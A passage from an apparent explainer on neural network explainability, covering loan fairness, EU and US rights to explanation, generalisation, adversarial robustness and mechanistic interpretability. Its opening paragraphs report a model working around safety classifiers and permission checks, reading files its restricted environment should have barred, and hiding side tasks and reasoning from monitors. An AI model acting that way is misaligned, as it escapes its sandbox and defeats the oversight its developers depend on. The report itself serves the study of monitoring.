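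By September, internal analysis had a smaller place in the published assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers it in about four pages, in a part on whether the overall assessment is reliable. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. An outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in its restricted environment to read files that should have been inaccessible. But the model was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which would make a reliable view of its internal activity more valuable.

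In the same card, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because it became less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The evidence from those tests was the behavior of earlier models.

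## Fairness and the legal duty to explain decisions

A network can work as its developers intended and still make unjust decisions. The 2020 version of the field guide covers this problem under its fourth trait, ethics, which means respecting a moral code that the user defines. Ras and colleagues suggest stating the code under which the system decides, so that each user can compare the network's reasoning with it. They don't recommend trying to make networks inherently ethical, because people and cultures disagree about what is ethical, and sometimes no possible decision satisfies every principle in a code.

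That comparison only works if the principles are precise enough to check. A lender's code might forbid exploiting people in financial trouble, but no simple measurement of the network's outputs could show whether the network does this. Counting is enough to check a rule that women and men must get loans at the same rate. This is probably why technical research has concentrated on fairness, which Ras and colleagues describe as the narrower aim of stopping networks from giving too much weight to undesirable features of the input. That aim leaves out much of ethics, since a lender that financially ruined its male and female customers equally often would still pass a test of fairness between the sexes.

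### Group and individual fairness

Group fairness, or demographic parity, requires that a model give each group the same share of a benefit. For loan applicants from two cities, this means

$$P(\text{approved} \mid \text{city A}) = P(\text{approved} \mid \text{city B})$$

In the field guide's example, one city has twice the population of the other and should receive twice as many approvals. This makes the approval rate for applicants equal only if people in both cities apply equally often.

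Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires that a model treat similar people similarly. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that applicant $x$ gets a loan, and let $d(x, x')$ measure how much two applicants differ in the respects that matter. Then

$$|p(x) - p(x')| \le d(x, x')$$

Suppose a bank has money for six loans. Eight people apply from city A and four from city B, and a model scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to repay.

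| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 65, 40, 35 | 72, 60, 45, 30 |
| Loans to the six highest scores | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Loans at equal rates | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

To reach equal rates, the bank has to refuse the applicant from city A who scored 70 and lend to the one from city B who scored 60. This violates individual fairness, at least if the score captures everything relevant.

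If banks avoided city B for decades, its residents may have short credit histories and therefore low scores, even though they would repay just as reliably as people with higher scores. The applicant with 60 may then be very similar to the one with 70, and much of the conflict disappears. Individual fairness depends on how $d$ is chosen, which is partly a moral decision.

Another definition, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. Suppose those applicants are the six highest scorers in city A and the two highest in city B. Lending by score gives loans to 83% of them in A and 50% in B, while equalizing overall approval rates gives loans to 67% in A and 100% in B, so neither policy provides equal opportunity. A bank would also struggle to check whether its policy meets this definition, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have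 repaid.

Engineers can enforce a definition of fairness without explaining the network. Ras and colleagues describe three stages at which engineers can do this. Before training, they can remove information that correlates with a sensitive attribute such as race. During training, they can penalise unfair decisions. After training, they can adjust the decisions, for example by using a cutoff of 75 for city A and 60 for city B.

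### What an explanation adds to counting outcomes

Approval rates can show a gap between groups but not its cause. A bank may be using postcodes directly, or incomes may differ between cities, and these causes need different remedies. Explanations can help to find the cause.

Explanations can also reveal differences in treatment that don't show up in approval rates. With cutoffs of 75 in city A and 60 in city B, the approval rate is 50% in both cities, but the applicant with a score of 70 can truthfully be told that they would have got the loan if they had lived in city B. But an applicant who sees only the explanation of their own refusal can't discover that a bank approves 62.5% of applicants from one city and 25% from the other. Discovering that requires records of many decisions, including each applicant's group.

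Companies often lack data on group membership because European law restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnicity. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act relaxed this restriction. Organisations that develop or use any AI system may now process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, subject to safeguards, though the amendment doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

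Explanations are a weak guide to whether a model discriminates by a protected attribute such as sex. A high importance score for the attribute does not prove that the model uses it to discriminate. A model can also discriminate without the attribute by using a proxy, an input that correlates with it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped people notice bias through the protected attribute itself, but not through a proxy. In both cases, explanations also tended to make people agree more with the model's biases. Telling people about the bias or the correlation helped them with proxy bias, but someone had to find the problem before they could be told.

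Explanations also affect how fair a system seems. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), an experiment with about 160 online workers, found that some kinds of explanation increased people's confidence that an algorithm was fair, while people considered other kinds inherently less fair. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) studied how such impressions affect people's decisions. Participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies, with advice from an AI and highlights of the words behind it. When the highlighted words were clearly related to gender, participants overrode more of the advice that matched gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants relied on the AI in ways that reinforced its stereotyped errors. The highlights did not help participants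 tell right advice from wrong in either case.

A company can give innocent-looking explanations for the decisions of a model that discriminates. Applicants' satisfaction with their explanations is therefore poor evidence of fairness, and it is still necessary to count outcomes by group to assess fairness.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the person can still express their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation"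 appears in the regulation's preamble but in neither of these articles, and lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to an explanation of significant automated decisions about them. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. It told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. The company provided nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had done enough.

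CK went to court again, and the judges noticed a more serious problem. The information Dun & Bradstreet had given her indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite. Even a clear explanation of the favourable score would therefore not explain the refusal. In the terms used for explanations of neural networks, such an explanation would be plausible but entirely unfaithful.

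An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should at least receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data lead to the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice chose a different standard. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company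 from this duty. If there really were two different results for CK, the company must explain the difference.

The Court also suggested that, in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the details were a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court rejected this general rule. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

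#### Can companies comply?

The Court required the explanation to be faithful, in that it must cover what the company "actually applied", and to be useful for contesting the decision. It did not require transparency in the sense of simulatability, since it regarded the formula as inadequate.

Companies can partly explain a decision by changing the input and running the network again. Suppose a network refuses an applicant who has a monthly income of €1,500 and one missed payment. The company deletes the missed payment from the input, runs the network again and gets an approval. It then restores the missed payment and finds that the network would also have approved the applicant with an income of €1,900. Both results describe how the network responds, whatever happens inside it, and a court's expert can check them by repeating the calculation.

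Attribution scores are less suitable because they may not help with the question that the Court suggested. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores from popular methods such as SHAP cannot in general be used to tell whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) mentions a Polish legal scholar who is more pessimistic still and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

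Counterfactuals don't fully explain the "principles" behind a decision, and no method can reliably reduce a deep network's calculation to a few principles that a customer would understand. But a lender doesn't have to use a deep network, because credit data usually come as tables, where readable models such as rule lists and additive models seem to lose little accuracy. Using a complex model doesn't exempt a lender from the duty to explain its decisions, so a lender that picks a model nobody can explain takes on an avoidable legal risk.

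#### When the right applies

A credit bureau calculates the score, but a bank or landlord usually makes the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score can itself count as an automated decision if the contract depends heavily on it. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary on the German site netzpolitik.org, describes how hard it remained for customers to prove that the score was decisive without seeing the bank's internal files.

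On 21 October 2026, in four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier for customers to prove that their credit score was decisive when a company turned them down. They now have to show only that SCHUFA sent their score to the company and that the company turned them down at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive, though SCHUFA can rebut this. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof.

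The judges also ruled that people have no right to this deeper explanation until a score has harmed them. All four claimants therefore have to return to the appeal court in Dresden. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* reports that this court had not established how the scores affected particular contracts. People can still ask at any time which data SCHUFA holds about them, so they can find a wrong entry early, but they cannot find out before a score harms them whether SCHUFA gives a correct entry unreasonable weight.

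Sometimes people lack basic information that requires no advance in explainability to provide, such as whether software makes decisions about them. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 drivers in France. According to Hunton's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022 without meaningful human involvement, and Uber had not told drivers enough about this. Uber has since changed its practices and has appealed.

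The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. A compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appears to have dropped the change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026).

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Article 13 covers what the developer of such a system must tell the organisations that use it, such as a bank. It doesn't entitle the bank's customers to anything. The system must be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups of people. They must also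 describe features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable".

The main property at issue here is appropriate reliance by the bank's staff, despite the word "transparent". Developers can measure accuracy by group with ordinary tests, and a bank will probably learn more about fairness from the results than from any heatmap. It is much less certain that explanations would help staff use the output appropriately, because in most of the experiments on reliance, explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

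The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed Article 13. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if they significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it can cover a loan officer who looks at a score and then decides. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right,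 which will probably limit its practical effect, according to an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply to these uses until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

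An organisation can describe a system's role without any special method, for example by explaining that a score below 600 meant automatic refusal, or that an employee saw the score and agreed with it. But if the score decided the outcome, the main elements of the decision presumably include whatever lowered the score, and the organisation faces the same problem of faithfulness as under the GDPR.

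*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations should also let people recognise breaches of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and then complain to the authorities. An explanation can easily reveal that no human was involved, but the reasons for one refusal will rarely reveal biased training data, which authorities are better placed to find. The amended Act lets bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation on AI systems through the market regulators. BEUC's more modest proposals seem easier to carry out. It wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons by a fixed deadline if they think they owe no explanation.

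### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, long before anyone used deep networks for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant its specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

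The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose their actual reasons for denying credit, even if an applicant would not understand how those reasons relate to creditworthiness. The explanation must therefore be faithful, but it need not be very useful, since the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how many more years the applicant would need.

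Even for a simple scorecard that adds up points, the principal reasons can depend on the method used to select them. The commentary accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. An invented example shows how the two can disagree:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
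|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 45 |
| Credit history | 10 | 25 | 22 |
| Time at address | 5 | 12 | 10 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points in either comparison, but it is in credit history when compared with those who just passed and in income when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are correct relative to their reference group, much as integrated gradients gives different scores with different reference inputs. A deep network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one must first obtain them from an attribution method, whose results may not be faithful to the network.

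### Reasons a person can use

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that most methods produce the wrong kind of explanation for people affected by a decision. They compare the simplified models that researchers fit to a network with scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but fails at very small and very large scales. A simplified model of a network also has limits. Experts who know them can use the model safely, but it may mislead a loan applicant, who doesn't know them. Even if the model is accurate for the applicant's own case, it isn't evidence that the network as a whole is acceptable.

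Drawing on research in philosophy and the social sciences, Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning they address why one thing happened rather than another. Their example is a creature with six legs and four wings, which someone takes for a bee. If told it has three wings, the person will assume that a bee lost one. If told it has two, they may decide it is a fly. A single importance score for "wings" cannot express this, but "with two wings, I would have called it a fly" is easy to understand. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore recommend interactive methods that help people discuss and contest decisions.

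Someone who wants to contest a decision may need a different explanation from someone who wants a better outcome next time. Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant after counting an unpaid debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The applicant needs to know that the bank counted this debt, and doesn't need advice on how to earn more. BEUC makes a similar point by quoting the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who says people need to see errors if they have a right to correct them, and the factors used in a decision if they have a right against discrimination.

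If the data are correct and the decision is lawful, applicants mainly want to know how to get a better result next time. Researchers use the term recourse for a person's ability to reverse a decision by changing things within their control. A counterfactual can suggest what to change, but it can describe the network accurately and still be bad advice. An applicant told that €400 more a month would have been enough might change jobs to earn it, only to be refused again because the new job resets "years with current employer" to zero. The bank may also have retrained the network in the meantime. For recourse to be dependable, the bank would have to promise to honour its advice for some period, which is more a matter of policy than of explanation methods.

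People affected by a decision usually care more about reasons they can act on than about an account of the mechanism, but they can seldom check whether those reasons are true. CK could understand the information she received, but it apparently described a different result from the one that lost her the contract. A data protection authority or a court may need the formula itself to discover such a mismatch, even though the Court of Justice considered it useless to CK as an explanation.

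## What explainability shares with research on learning, robustness and model internals

Much research examines how neural networks learn or calculate without trying to explain anything to anyone. In the 2020 version of their field guide to explainable deep learning, Ras and colleagues class such work as only associated with the field, however much it reveals about networks, because it does not directly aim to study explanations. They list four associated areas: the mechanism of learning, debugging, adversarial attacks and defences, and fairness.

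The test depends on what researchers intend, so similar experiments can fall on either side of it. Ras and colleagues' category for the mechanism of learning includes a 2014 study that found object detectors inside a network trained only to recognise types of scene. It also includes concept activation, which others treat as a kind of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues draw a line that is easier to check. Their criticisms apply to methods that claim to help particular people, but not to research on network internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding. Such research has to be right about networks, but it doesn't also have to be useful to someone, as an explanation does.

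### How networks learn

A network is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also does well on inputs it did not see in training. Let $L_S(h)$ be the share of training examples that a model $h$ gets wrong, and $L_D(h)$ its probability of error on a new example. Classical learning theory limits the gap between them,

$$|L_D(h) - L_S(h)|$$

and the limit is tighter when training chooses from a less flexible class of models. If no model in the class could fit pure noise, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern.

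Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this reasoning works for deep networks. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a frog might have the label "truck". Then they trained standard image networks with the usual settings. One network, with about 1.6 million weights, gave these results:

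| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised the random labels perfectly, but its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Memorising them took only a small multiple of the usual training time. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, the network fitted 95.20% of the labels.

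The experiment rules out the explanation that networks generalise because they are unable to memorise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that it also rules out the idea that training in practice reaches only a small, simple subset of the possible networks, because training should then have failed on random labels. Regularisation, which means techniques that discourage memorising, cannot be the main explanation either, since two such techniques raised accuracy on the true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

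The experiment with random labels does not explain individual decisions. If the network labels a new photograph "frog", the experiment does not show whether it used the frog's outline or the pond. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish between not knowing what a network has learned and not knowing how it came to learn it. The experiment bears on how networks learn.

This work gave explainability researchers a useful control. As a sanity check, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from networks trained on true labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. The comparison was possible only because networks can memorise false labels.

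#### Where the theory stands

Is there still a mystery? Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks that generalisation never needed rethinking, because decades-old theorems already cover these results. One of them gives each possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before training, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. For $n$ training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

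$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

If models with short descriptions get more weight, a network that compresses to a small file has a strong guarantee, regardless of how many other networks training could have produced.

A rough calculation shows how this separates the two networks in the table. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and each bit of file size adds about 0.69 to $\log\frac{1}{P(h)}$. Suppose the network with true labels compressed to 4,000 bits (an invented and very optimistic figure). Its error on new images would be at most about 17 percentage points above its training error. Memorising 50,000 random labels takes at least 3.3 bits each, or about 166,000 bits in total. The term the theorem adds to the training error is then greater than 1, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1.

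Sterkenburg and colleagues find such appeals to simplicity unsatisfying. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and a language that gives one model a short description can give another a long one. They argue that many recent accounts call some property of an individual network "simple" and rely on that label where the classical theory relied on a theorem. Wilson does have a theorem, but it holds for any weighting of models fixed in advance, including one that favours absurd models. It can be used to show that a particular network generalises, but it doesn't explain why training so often finds networks that can be described briefly in a sensible language.

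Experimenters disagree about how much a network's ability to generalise is due to the training procedure. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes two comparisons of ordinary training with drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. One group found that the randomly drawn networks generalised about as well as trained ones, while Peleg and Hein found that they did worse.

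In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see a "mechanics" of learning emerging, which predicts average quantities during training much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas. One practical result is that engineers can now tune the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one. But Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in everyday practice, and they list as an open question whether training minimises any precise form of complexity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of the theory, finds several partial theories but no single theorem that unifies them.

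The most important open question for explainability is what a feature is. People who use sparse autoencoders assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activity and that only a few are active at once. Simon and colleagues hope to derive from the training process when such assumptions hold. Theorists have also taken up problems from explainability research. For example, researchers who examined the internals of small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, found that the networks represented numbers as waves, and theorists have since tried to explain why training produces this representation.

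### Adversarial examples and cleaner gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network go wrong. If $x$ is a photograph with the correct label $y$, and the network $f$ classifies it correctly, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example when

$$f(x+\delta) \ne y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change so small that a person would still give the label $y$. Attackers often choose which pixels to change by using the gradient, the same quantity that researchers draw as a saliency map.

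A common defence is adversarial training, which chooses the weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error. For each training image, the program searches for the most damaging change within the limit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

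In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robust networks may have to use different features from ordinary ones. In a version of their example with illustrative numbers, the label is +1 or −1, and one feature equals the label 95% of the time. Another 900 features are almost pure noise, each with a mean of 0.1 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the 900 has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on it. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label makes that average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because a shift of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1. For data like these, Tsipras and colleagues showed that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

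Adversarial training also had an unintended effect on the gradient maps of image networks, which tend to look grainy. It made them match what people see in the picture much better. The researchers' explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny changes that people ignore too.

The effect doesn't depend on one training method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training networks directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the networks became significantly more robust. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), the match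 improved as robustness increased to an intermediate level, then got worse as it increased further.

#### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

A map that looks right to people is plausible, but it may not be faithful to the network. The gradient of an ordinary network is an exact derivative, so if it looks like noise, the map is accurate and the network really does respond to scattered pixels in a way that makes no sense to people. The cleaner map comes from a robust network that uses different features, so a hospital that runs the ordinary network can't use that map to explain the ordinary network's diagnoses.

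Some evidence suggests that the gradients of robust networks are more informative, as well as better looking. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used artificial images with two blocks, only one of which was relevant to the label. The gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted the irrelevant block, because other images in the dataset had the relevant content there. Adversarially trained networks largely avoided this fault.

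Whether it is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. A network that has learned to use both locations would probably respond if someone drew a digit in the empty block, so the gradient may correctly show what *could* change the output. But most people read a heatmap as showing what produced the present output, and read that way, it is misleading. Robust training seems to bring what could change the output closer to what produced it, so the usual reading is less often wrong. It does so by changing the network, which sometimes reduces accuracy, and a developer has to decide whether that is worth it.

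Ras and colleagues suggest that explanations could help detect attacks, because an explanation that makes no sense for the given input and output may be a sign of one. This requires explanations to be sensible and stable when there is no attack.

### When the explanation changes and the output does not

In 2018 David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed measuring the stability of an explanation by how fast it changes as the input changes. If $e(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, the measure is

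$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} \frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

A low value means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Suppose the gradient is used to explain the boiler alarm, which measures the difference between two thermometers. At readings of 73 and 70, the gradient is the same for all nearby readings, so the value is 0. Going from 70.1 and 70 to 70 and 70.1 moves the input by about 0.14 and the gradient by about 2.8, a ratio of 20, although the output is 0.1 both times. The ratio grows without limit as the two readings get closer, yet the gradient is correct on each side of the point where they are equal. Instability can therefore come from the network itself, and a method that smoothed it away would be less faithful.

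In other cases the explanation method is at fault. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite an experiment in which researchers added a constant to the input data. The network's predictions stayed the same, but several kinds of saliency map became wrong. The same thing happens if an engineer switches the boiler's thermometers from Celsius to kelvin, which adds 273 to both readings. The difference between them is still 3, so the alarm behaves as before. But a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, which gave scores of 73 and −70, now gives 346 and −343, even though only the scale's zero point has changed.

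People can also cause such changes deliberately. In 2017 Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for hard-to-see alterations to photographs that moved the highlighted region without changing the predicted label. An organisation that wanted to hide what its network uses could do the same.

#### Robust explanations and robust methods

Schuster and Boge propose to separate two properties that researchers often call by the same name. An *explanation* is robust if different methods with the same goal arrive at it. A *method* is robust if it gives similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. Let $z$ be an input together with the network's output, $X(z)$ the explanation, $d'$ a distance between cases and $d$ a distance between explanations. A robust method then satisfies

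$$d'(z_1,z_2) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_1),X(z_2)\big) < \delta$$

$$d'(z_1,z_2) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_1),X(z_2)\big) > \delta'$$

with tolerances that depend on the context. They recommend testing each method by these conditions before checking whether several methods agree, because unreliable methods may agree by accident or share a fault.

Most stability tests check only the condition on similar cases, so a method that returned the same grey square for every photograph would pass perfectly. The condition on different cases rules out that method and also counts against the heatmaps in an example from Rudin, which are nearly identical even though one is meant to explain why a picture shows a husky and the other why it shows a flute.

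An edge filter, which ignores the network, is harder to rule out. It may pass both conditions on an ordinary collection of photographs, because similar photographs have similar edges and different photographs have different ones. Adversarial examples can expose it, since the edges stay almost the same while the output changes. Comparing networks can also expose it, because Schuster and Boge also require a method to give different explanations for sufficiently different networks. Adebayo's sanity checks test this requirement by randomising the network's weights.

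Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, but their claim that an explanation which fails their criteria cannot be reliable goes too far. When the boiler's readings are nearly equal, its gradient is right but fails the condition on similar cases. Requiring methods to agree is also doubtful, since the gradient and integrated gradients can disagree without either being wrong. Failing the criteria is a better reason to investigate an explanation than to reject it.

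### Research on model internals

Researchers who study the parts of a trained network often call their work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of "mechanistic":

| Use | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
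| Narrow cultural | Any research from the community that calls itself mechanistic |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

Induction heads fit the narrow technical use of "mechanistic". These are parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern. Given the text "ABABA", they locate an earlier "A" and promote the token that followed it, "B", as the next token. Researchers can test this by intervening on those parts. Some researchers now also require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not meet that standard, because they don't explain how the model recognises the repetition. By contrast, LIME treats a network as a black box, so applying it to a language model is mechanistic only in the broad cultural sense.

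#### How two communities came to study the same models

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he worked on image networks at OpenAI. Most interpretability research on images then used saliency maps, which researchers increasingly doubted, and Olah wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from that work. In 2021 he and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models.

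Language researchers had been doing similar work for years. They had published analyses of what networks learn about grammar since at least 2016, and their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018. They already used probes, studied single neurons and intervened on networks to test their findings. The mechanistic approach had departed from earlier work on images, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that researchers who applied it to language were continuing an existing field without realizing it.

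The newcomers differed from the older researchers mainly in culture. Many were new to the study of language or to machine learning, and came because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity and hoped that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, where many of the older researchers didn't see their work. When they began to appear at academic conferences, the older researchers complained publicly that they were reinventing known tools. The boundary between the two groups' work was hard to define in technical terms. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for it, which used the technique to edit a model.

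This separation made it easier to overlook known problems. By 2018 language researchers had found that, without proper controls, probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2025 Heap and colleagues had to give a similar warning about sparse autoencoders after testing them on random networks, a control that someone who knew the older literature would have thought of at once.

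#### One field or two?

Saphra and Wiegreffe want the two communities that study the internals of language models to connect, since they share methods and curiosity about the same models. Their case is strong, but it is less clear that this work belongs together with explainability as a whole, which includes counterfactuals for loan applicants and heatmaps for radiologists.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the best reasons for distinguishing them. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's at each layer. Matching the network's outputs is not enough. For example,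 a description of the two-neuron boiler alarm perfectly predicts the output of the one-neuron version but gets its mechanism wrong.

By this standard, "you would have got the loan with €400 more a month" is not a mechanistic explanation, even if it is true and useful. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) similarly argue that ordinary explainability divides the problem into pieces and never shows how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether the system is safe.

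In practice, these areas of research have already largely merged. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, 19% with mechanistic interpretability, and 18% with attribution and saliency maps. The categories overlap, but work on internals is clearly now part of explainability research at these conferences. Researchers also borrow methods in both directions. Olah meant the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the work from saliency methods, but mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution to find which internal parts matter.

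The more important division may be within mechanistic interpretability. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp, which wants a full scientific theory of what networks compute, and a pragmatic camp, which wants targeted interventions for particular problems. Researchers in the ambitious camp can reasonably claim the exemption that Moshkovitz and colleagues grant to basic science. But when a company cites a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" in deciding whether to release a model, the label serves as an explanation for the people who read it. Causal tests can show that the feature affects the model's behaviour, but not whether the label leads those readers to a better decision. Testing that requires the kind of experiment that researchers have run with radiologists and factory workers.

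## Why the ability to explain is poorly defined

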